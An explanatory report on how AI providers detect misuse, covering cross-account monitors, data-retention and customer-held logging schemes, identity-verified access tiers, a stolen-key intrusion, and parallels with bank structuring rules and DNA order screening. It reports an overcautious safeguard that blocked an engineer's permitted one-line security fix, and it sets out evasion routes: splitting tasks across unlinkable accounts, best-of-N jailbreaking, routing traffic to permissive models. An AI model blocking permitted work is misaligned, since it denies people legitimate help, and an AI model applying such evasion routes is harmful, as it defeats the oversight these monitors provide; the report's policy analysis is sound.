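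In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of whether monitors block honest users. They assembled 11,393 harmless requests that asked for the same things as the requests in their attacks, and assumed that an attacker could use accounts the provider could not link. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten policies they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users. Their adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped none of the attacks within these limits.

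This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' results. Their monitor could use the difference between an attack and ordinary programming, a difference that Sun and colleagues had removed. Real traffic lies between these two cases, and how close it is to each depends on the subject. Few people outside security work ask for anything like an exploit, whereas millions ask for help with emails and web pages.

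None of the studies reproduces that mixture. In Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' later steps and the simulated results of their tools. Language models also marked where the harm began in the transcripts with a harmful user. A second model repeated this for 40 of them and chose exactly the same message in only 27. Sun and colleagues' matching requests were also largely machine-written. The comparisons between monitors on the same data are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates. It is fairly safe to conclude that reading across sessions finds attacks that separate judgements miss. To learn how many of its customers a monitor would wrongly flag, a provider has to test the monitor on its own traffic.

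One of Sun and colleagues' ten policies had exact information about what each request would contribute to an attack, but it still had to block more than a fifth of the matching honest requests to stop every attack. Understanding the text better would not have helped, because the policy lacked information about which accounts belonged to the same attacker. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs reliable evidence that links accounts, or a way to make new accounts costly to obtain.

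## Keeping records and checking identities

A monitor can read across sessions only if the provider stores them, and many large businesses buy AI on the condition that the provider stores none. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under this arrangement, called zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. Safety classifiers can still check each call as it arrives, but the provider cannot review the call later.

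ZDR may not remove every record. OpenAI normally keeps logs of business traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these can include both the text and metadata such as a classifier's verdicts. According to OpenAI's documentation, ZDR excludes the customer's content from the logs, but the verdicts seem to remain. A provider could then still notice an account that triggers a classifier forty times in a week. It would miss someone who splits a project into fifty harmless-looking questions, because those questions don't trigger the classifier and their text isn't kept.

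### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its strongest models. On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts to these models and their answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements that customers already had. Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

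The company's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion. Espionage seems the stronger reason for keeping text, because the tasks in the 2025 espionage campaign looked legitimate one at a time. A provider can count blocked jailbreak attempts from the verdicts alone, without keeping the prompts.

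By default, only software reads the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

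Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't argued that 30 days is the right retention period. A patient attacker can exploit any limit. Suppose again that an account's odds of misuse start at 1 to 100,000 and double with each suspicious call. Seventeen calls raise the odds above even, but if the user sends one every three days, any 30-day window contains only ten, and the odds reach about 1 to 98. That may justify a closer look but not a ban. A provider could avoid the problem by keeping the running odds after it deletes the text, but a reviewer would then have little to check them against.

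Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

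Regulated firms had more practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a firm which lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow Anthropic's reviewers to see them. Whatever the policy on reviewers, stored text can also be stolen, or a court can demand it. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times made OpenAI keep conversations that were due for deletion, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI said that this didn't affect its ZDR customers, whose data it had never held.

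### Records that stay with the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both systems let software look for patterns across many calls while keeping the text away from the provider's staff.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the automated check reads | Who receives an alert | Who may read the text |
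|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary ZDR | Nobody at OpenAI, after processing | Each call separately | OpenAI, as a limited signal | The customer, if it kept a copy |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Many calls together, over 30 days | Anthropic | Approved reviewers, for instance after a flag |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form that only the customer's keys unlock | Related calls together | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
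| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud storage | A rolling window of calls | The customer | The customer's staff |

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what Private Safety Processing might find. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. If the software connects them, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the suspected activity and can decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can appeal by sharing the conversations. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under ZDR, because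 US law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic's system looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to find the conversations in its own storage, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the check.

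More than 100 customers, including large American banks, helped Anthropic design the system. Wells Fargo's head of information security said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, and that a firm receiving the alerts needs staff to handle them. Anthropic charges nothing, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

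The promise that no employee can see the text is weaker than it may sound, because the customer still has to trust that the AI company's software does only what the company says. As the DeepLearning.AI article points out, software has to unlock a conversation before scanning it, wherever the customer stores it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Tetali, describes ways to rely less on trust, including confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. Software updates, appeals and security incidents remain difficult, because each may require somebody to change the program or look at the text.

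Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported in late November that Anthropic's system had entered public beta, a trial open to customers before the full release. It does not yet support Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI's documentation now offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing to customers who set up their own storage, and cites the technical white paper the company had promised for September. OpenAI's consumer plans are still not covered.

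*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described Anthropic's September announcement as a retreat after pressure from businesses. That is true for some customers, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions released in November. Until the new system is fully available, organisations that Anthropic considers eligible may use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, for instance after misuse.

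### When the alert goes to the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. Suppose a bank's AI agent exploits a flaw to get into an internal database that nobody asked it to open. The bank can stop the agent at once and, unlike Anthropic, knows whether anyone had authorised the access. Alerts also work if a single employee misuses the account, as long as they go to the security team and not the employee.

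Alerting an organisation may do more harm than good if the organisation itself is the wrongdoer. The platform in the chikungunya case hid the origin of its traffic and already sent some questions to more permissive models. Alerts would have shown its operator which activity attracted attention, and the operator could have sent more of it elsewhere.

OpenAI has a partial answer, since it also receives the category and severity, but it can't check either against the text. When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong, so if OpenAI suspended customers on a label alone, it would mostly suspend honest ones. If it first asks for the conversations, it depends on the customer it suspects to cooperate. An honest customer might also be unable to cooperate, because the rules that keep a law firm's files away from OpenAI's reviewers still apply when the firm wants to appeal.

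For such cases, OpenAI reserves the right to end ZDR for a customer's use of particular models and retain content in one of two ways. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content encrypted, and no human reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is stricter, staff may read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to honest firms but also gives a customer who is misusing the models time to leave.

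Anthropic has said less about what it would do. Its announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also says that the system allows the company to "detect and respond to misuse", so it presumably keeps some way to intervene. But neither text explains what Anthropic learns when the software opens a Safety Case.

The gap matters less if dishonest organisations can't get ZDR. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons programme, and banks already monitor their staff for misconduct. Companies that build products on Claude are a greater concern, because Anthropic lets some of them offer ZDR to their own business customers. These companies may know little about how those customers use Claude.

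The provider loses some ability to detect misuse even when all its customers are honest. An attacker who holds keys from five companies could spread one operation over all five, and each company's storage would contain a fifth of the evidence. Brown and colleagues' monitor, which groups related requests from all of a provider's accounts, is meant for this situation. A check that runs separately on each customer's data would miss the connection unless it exported something the provider could compare, such as the numerical summaries their monitor uses. Anthropic says that detection requires comparing data across accounts, but it may mean only accounts belonging to one customer.

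The provider's investigators would also learn less. Much of what is publicly known about divided attacks comes from staff who compared suspicious sessions, as in Anthropic's report of September 2026. If a similar operation ran through a customer that keeps its own records, outsiders might not hear of it unless the customer disclosed it.

### One model, two answers

A provider can also check who its users are before they send a request. Under trusted access, users whose identity and work the provider has verified get answers that the model or its safeguards would withhold from others. For example, if a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to write an exploit, the request goes to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1, which is the same network with looser safeguards, can answer that request for an approved penetration tester.

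OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, separates the permission from the request even more clearly. According to OpenAI, reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved customer has to turn them on for a request. The same tester can therefore send the same words to GPT-6.2 Astra twice and get a refusal with the setting off and help with it on, because the permission adds information that the words don't contain.

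Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. One of them, Defense Access, is for work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply by describing their security work and showing a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number.

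Red Team Access also allows penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, each for up to 75 people. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

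Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on single calls for approved users in exchange for closer supervision of their accounts. These users have to accept data retention unless Anthropic has already exempted them for Fable or Mythos, and by default Anthropic's staff must be able to review automated flags. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support such review, so most of its customers can't join. Users need separate approval to serve outside clients, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. The photo ID and selfie go to a contractor, Persona, though *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to consider an appeal.

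In October, Anthropic listed further grounds for turning away even a genuine organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are closer to the US government's concern in June than a nationality test is, because they are about where the capability might end up.

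OpenAI divides Daybreak into Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Red, for authorised attacks on systems and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass checks that include a government ID, and since September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Customers may use Daybreak only internally, and approval doesn't include zero data retention (ZDR). A project with ZDR that uses GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for approved Red customers, must also have Private Safety Processing.

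In biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. At the launch in August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more. The program is an option for scientists whose questions Fable diverts, such as a chemist developing a drug from snake venom. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly gives selected institutions more detailed answers to dual-use questions, while OpenAI's models still block help with weapons.

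For its ordinary models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of the applicant's identity, institution and authority to apply, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must name someone to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims that arise if someone breaches the terms while using its access. These conditions shift part of the job of judging purpose to an employer, who can visit the laboratory and ask what the work is for.

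### An engineer who wanted to fix a bug

In November, a senior product engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a project he was working on. He writes in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) that Claude found an issue with a one-line fix, but that the safeguards then stopped the work.

He decided against the verification programme because he would have had to wait several days, give up any exemption from data retention and hand over an ID, with no guarantee of approval. Instead, he chose GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model that a European company hosted for him. He used it to prove that the problem existed, to help fix it and to confirm that the fix worked. He pointed out that criminals don't apply for approval either.

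Anthropic probably didn't mean to block most of this work, because its rules let anyone use its general models to review code and repair known flaws. The block may have been a mistake, or Claude may have started to prove that an attacker could use the flaw, which is the kind of work the programme is for. In either case, the block achieved little if GLM 5.3 could do the job. One engineer's experience doesn't show how often this happens, but his complaint about the delay is reasonable. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is fast for a background check, but that is still a long time to wait when a live product has a known flaw.

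An ID would also have confirmed only his name, and the relevant fact was that he controlled the product. Anthropic already asks applicants who use Claude through a cloud service to run a command showing that they administer the account. For a live website, a provider could similarly ask the user to publish a code there. This would be better evidence of permission to test the site than a passport, and less intrusive. It wouldn't work for source code, which anyone may have copied, and an attacker who had already taken over the site could also pass the check.

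### What a verified name is worth

Identity checks can still change the right decision about a request. Suppose 200,000 people ask for a working exploit and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 200, mean harm. A verification programme keeps out 95% of the harmful users. It also loses 20% of the honest users, because some fail the check and others, like the engineer, never apply. That leaves 50 harmful users among 159,250, or about 1 in 3,200.

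If helping a dishonest user does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking an honest one, the provider should block whenever more than 1 sender in 1,001 is dishonest. It should therefore refuse the unverified group and help the verified one, although both send the same text. This is a good reason to have tiers, but the provider would still refuse the 39,800 honest people who remain unverified. At a ratio of 10,000, it should refuse both groups or check more strictly.

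Verification probably keeps out casual offenders better than those with a real employer and a professional certificate, but the figures don't account for this difference. Identity also doesn't reveal the purpose of a particular call. An approved tester can examine a client's network on Monday and a former employer's on Tuesday, using the same name and the same kind of request. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to confirm that their tests have authorisation, but this is a promise about future work and doesn't verify the Tuesday request.

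### Three weeks with a stolen key

An identity check doesn't help if someone else is using the account. In the stolen-key case from the September 2026 report, Anthropic suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In several break-ins, the attackers took a target's AI keys, the strings of characters a program sends to prove which customer it belongs to, from the companies that supplied the target's business software. For about three weeks, an attacker used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit organisation.

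Each request carried the credentials of a real customer. A key stolen from a customer the provider trusted more would have been more useful to the thief. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, so the case doesn't show that anyone has stolen trusted access to those, but it does show how easily criminals can find keys. One of the operators downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

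The verification programme's rules reduce this risk. An approved organisation must replace its keys at least every seven days, so a key like the stolen one would have stopped working within a week. From 15 December, Defense Access will stop accepting keys of this kind. Anthropic recommends that a program instead prove its identity each time and receive a short-lived credential, which leaves much less for a thief to find in an app.

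A thief who still has access to the company's systems may be able to get the new credentials too. Every request will then appear to come from the company, and the best remaining clue is a change in behaviour, such as a retailer's account that suddenly starts testing other firms' passwords. Noticing that change requires a record of what the account did before. In this case the alert should go to the customer, because it knows that the work isn't its own and can cancel the credentials.

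## Bank transactions and DNA orders: two older answers

American banks have had to look for unusual behaviour by their customers since the 1990s. An older and much simpler rule, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and a Treasury regulation of 1972, requires them to report any cash transaction above $10,000. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that the report names the person who handles the cash and anyone that person is acting for. The report doesn't imply wrongdoing, because a bank files the same form for a restaurant's weekend takings as for a drug dealer's and doesn't have to guess which it has received.

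### Adding up the cash

A customer can try to avoid the report by dividing the money, so since 1987 banks have had to add some transactions together. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in or out on one business day. Transactions at all its American branches count toward the total. A customer who deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on Monday triggers a report if the bank knows that the same person made all three deposits. Spreading those deposits over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday doesn't trigger one, and the rule doesn't combine deposits at different banks.

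Congress had already made the splitting itself a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who divides transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, whether at one bank or several. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The money doesn't have to come from crime, so people can commit the offence with their own savings, but only if they intend to evade the report. A café owner who deposits $4,000 every evening because the café took $4,000 that day doesn't commit the offence.

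The deposits look identical to the bank in both cases. Another kind of report, which Congress authorised in 1992, helps it tell them apart. eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if the bank has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or are designed to evade the rules. The bank must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer if it knows of no reasonable explanation. Three deposits of $4,000 are normal for the café but strange for a student without a job. The bank can learn from the customer's history what it can't learn from the deposits, much as a verified employer can add information about a request to a model.

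The bank normally has 30 days to file a SAR and must not tell the customer about it. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report. Neither kind of report requires the bank to refuse the money.

### How many reports prove useful

Banks and other firms filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

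Investigators never open most of the cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure leaves out some agencies' use of copies in their own systems. It also doesn't show whether the opened reports helped or whether the unopened ones deterred anybody.

Data from the tax authority's criminal investigators allow a better comparison of the two kinds of report. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the investigations they opened in 2025 originated from a filing under the Act. Of these, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a cash report. SARs therefore started about ten times as many investigations, and because firms filed far fewer of them, each SAR was roughly forty times as likely to start one. These figures cover only one agency, and a cash report can still supply evidence after an investigation has begun.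 But they suggest that a judgement about a customer's behaviour produces better leads than an amount alone.

FinCEN also reports that 88.6% of the cases these investigators opened had a filing associated with the main subject. This is weaker evidence that the filings are useful, since anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have some whether or not they have committed a crime.

Raising the threshold would remove many unread reports. By GAO's estimate, $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and a threshold at that level would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90%. A more modest bill would raise it to $30,000 (Office of Senator Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). But the IRS says the median amounts in the cash reports its investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543, so the bill would eliminate at least half of the reports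 that investigators found relevant. Anyone setting the threshold for a safety classifier faces the same difficulty, because the useful flags may also be close to the threshold.

### Screening an order for DNA

A company that makes synthetic DNA receives each order as a string of letters. Before making the molecule and posting it to the customer, a careful supplier compares the string with known sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes shared software that does this partly by looking for the closest matches to regulated pathogens.

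The supplier also considers the buyer. Under guidance from the US health department, HHS, suppliers should verify a customer's legitimacy if the order contains a "sequence of concern", or if the customer wants to buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. An order that is reasonable from a vaccine institute may be alarming from a buyer with no laboratory.

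A DNA fragment can be ambiguous because part of a dangerous bacterium's DNA may also occur in a harmless relative. Under the 2024 US framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security summarises it, suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and disregard a match with a regulated organism if the identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated one. This spared a lot of ordinary research, but a supplier can't tell from such a fragment what the customer is building.

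Suppliers have disagreed with officials about how much to automate this judgement. The government's 2010 guidance advised suppliers to classify an order by its single best match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person read the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government conceded in its guidance that clear criteria for when an order needs a human reviewer would be hard to write.

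### The new American policy and divided orders

The 2010 guidance was voluntary. The government revised it in 2023 and then made screening a condition of federal research funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether one existed.

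The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools, partly by trying to defeat them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

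The US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded buyers, although some suppliers may screen everyone. They also leave the problem of divided orders largely open. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order among several suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The requirements listed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative don't include a duty to combine one customer's orders from different firms. Screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could connect two suspicious orders but not pieces that nobody had flagged.

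The eight years of records may help investigators reconstruct a divided purchase, but only once they have a reason to look. A June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, calls for Congress to require records, partly because of cases where "individual sequences would not raise concern in isolation". According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2026), which helped organise the letter, its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA. The policy report *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* treats detecting orders split across suppliers as a separate research question.

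International rules are less developed. The industry consortium has a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, but membership is voluntary. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American effort with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that if suppliers must screen to sell in the American market, screening may spread abroad through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. But if foreign suppliers adopted the same screening without sharing records, an order split between two countries would still look like two unrelated purchases.

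### Comparing them with calls to a model

| | Cash | Synthetic DNA | Calls to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first check measures | Dollars | Similarity to listed sequences | The likely meaning and use of a text |
| Customer's identity | Banks must verify it | Certified suppliers must verify it | In the US, mostly the provider's choice |
| Who receives reports | FinCEN | Federal authorities such as the FBI | No general US equivalent |
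| Sharing between firms | A legal channel for suspected laundering | No listed duty to combine orders | Mostly voluntary |
| Effect on an honest customer | Paperwork, but the bank can take the cash | A check and perhaps a delay | A refusal, a weaker answer or a review |

The rule for adding up cash is the hardest feature to copy, because fifty harmless-looking answers have no objective total the way two $6,000 deposits do. The closest equivalent is the list of capabilities that Isak and Dressman's monitor keeps for each user, and it works only for attacks that an expert has already described.

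Pieces of DNA are easier to assess together than pieces of prose because software can test whether they would join into a listed sequence. But the list is becoming less dependable. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites NIST's warning that AI could design dangerous sequences that current tools can't detect. HHS (2023) wanted screening to expand beyond regulated organisms to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Suppliers would then increasingly have to judge what a sequence does, which is closer to what a safety classifier does.

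A law against splitting requests would be difficult to write. Bank customers can know the reporting threshold, so dividing $12,000 into three deposits can be good evidence that someone wanted to stay below it. A model's users don't know its classifier's threshold, and they divide tasks for ordinary reasons, such as checking one part of a program before starting the next. The law could cover only people who split a task to cause serious harm, but a prosecutor who could prove that purpose could often charge them with another crime. Providers can more easily forbid evasion in their terms and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the groups that divided up their weapons and hacking projects.

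AI providers could technically require identification too, and this would address the weakness that Sun and colleagues exposed when they gave attackers accounts that the provider couldn't link. A bank can add up deposits across its branches because it knows the depositor's name. If OpenAI had verified every user's name, it might have found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account before the shooting. But required identification would have a serious drawback, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and many might stop if they had to show a passport first. A duty to verify users only for the most dangerous capabilities would resemble the HHS guidance, which asks for verification when an order contains a sequence of concern. Anthropic and OpenAI already have voluntary programmes of this kind.

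### Reports and shared evidence

The suspicious activity report seems the most useful precedent for AI. It starts from a pattern of activity and the customer's normal behaviour, not a fixed list of forbidden requests. It allows time for review and goes to a body that also receives reports from other firms. Reporting to a specialist public body would be a milder step than calling the police, so a company could do it on weaker evidence than OpenAI's old criteria required.

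A serious objection to copying this system for AI is that a suspicious activity report (SAR) mostly describes payments, while a report on a chatbot user might reveal the person's private thoughts. Banks also have a strong incentive to report too much, since the law protects them when they file and FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. If an AI company with 500 million users reported one in 1,000 of them each year, it would file 500,000 reports, most of them about people who meant no harm. An AI version would therefore need narrow categories, such as weapons capable of mass killing, and strict limits on who could read the reports and for how long.

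The secrecy rule also matters because Anthropic's new safeguards alert the customer even if the customer is the wrongdoer. A public body could let an AI provider report a suspicious organisation without the organisation being alerted, though someone would still need to see enough of the text to make the report useful.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets registered firms, including banks, share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 firms had registered by 2025, according to FinCEN. Only about 65,480 suspicious activity reports that year, roughly 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing, but some of them may have depended on facts that no single bank had. AI companies already exchange some findings, as when Anthropic's report helped OpenAI link two influence operations. Legal protection for sharing narrowly defined evidence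 would make this easier, but it would help less if each company knew the suspect only by a different anonymous email address.

NIST could play the same role for AI that it plays in DNA screening, with fewer risks to privacy. A public laboratory can test a company's classifiers without learning anything about its customers, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with Fable 5. The government could also require agencies and grant recipients to buy AI only from providers that pass. As with DNA, this rule would not cover private buyers, and providers that skip the tests would have lower costs.

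Benchtop synthesisers show where the comparison with DNA fails. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The maker can build that check into the hardware. Someone who downloads an AI model can run it with software that has no such check, and no supplier receives their requests.

### What honest customers pay

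The banks' experience also suggests caution about exemptions for trusted customers. If an exemption is more trouble than the restriction it removes, many of the honest people it is meant for won't use it. Banks can exempt some businesses from cash reports, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because documenting an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 instead of applying to Anthropic's verification programme made a similar calculation.

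Adding up evidence can create extra work. Some banks record who is handling the cash in transactions of $500 or more, in case later transactions take the day's total past $10,000. Much of that information is never reported. One large bank described cash reports listing more than 750 parties. Investigators told GAO that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. An AI provider that groups similar requests from many accounts could create the same problem for its reviewers.
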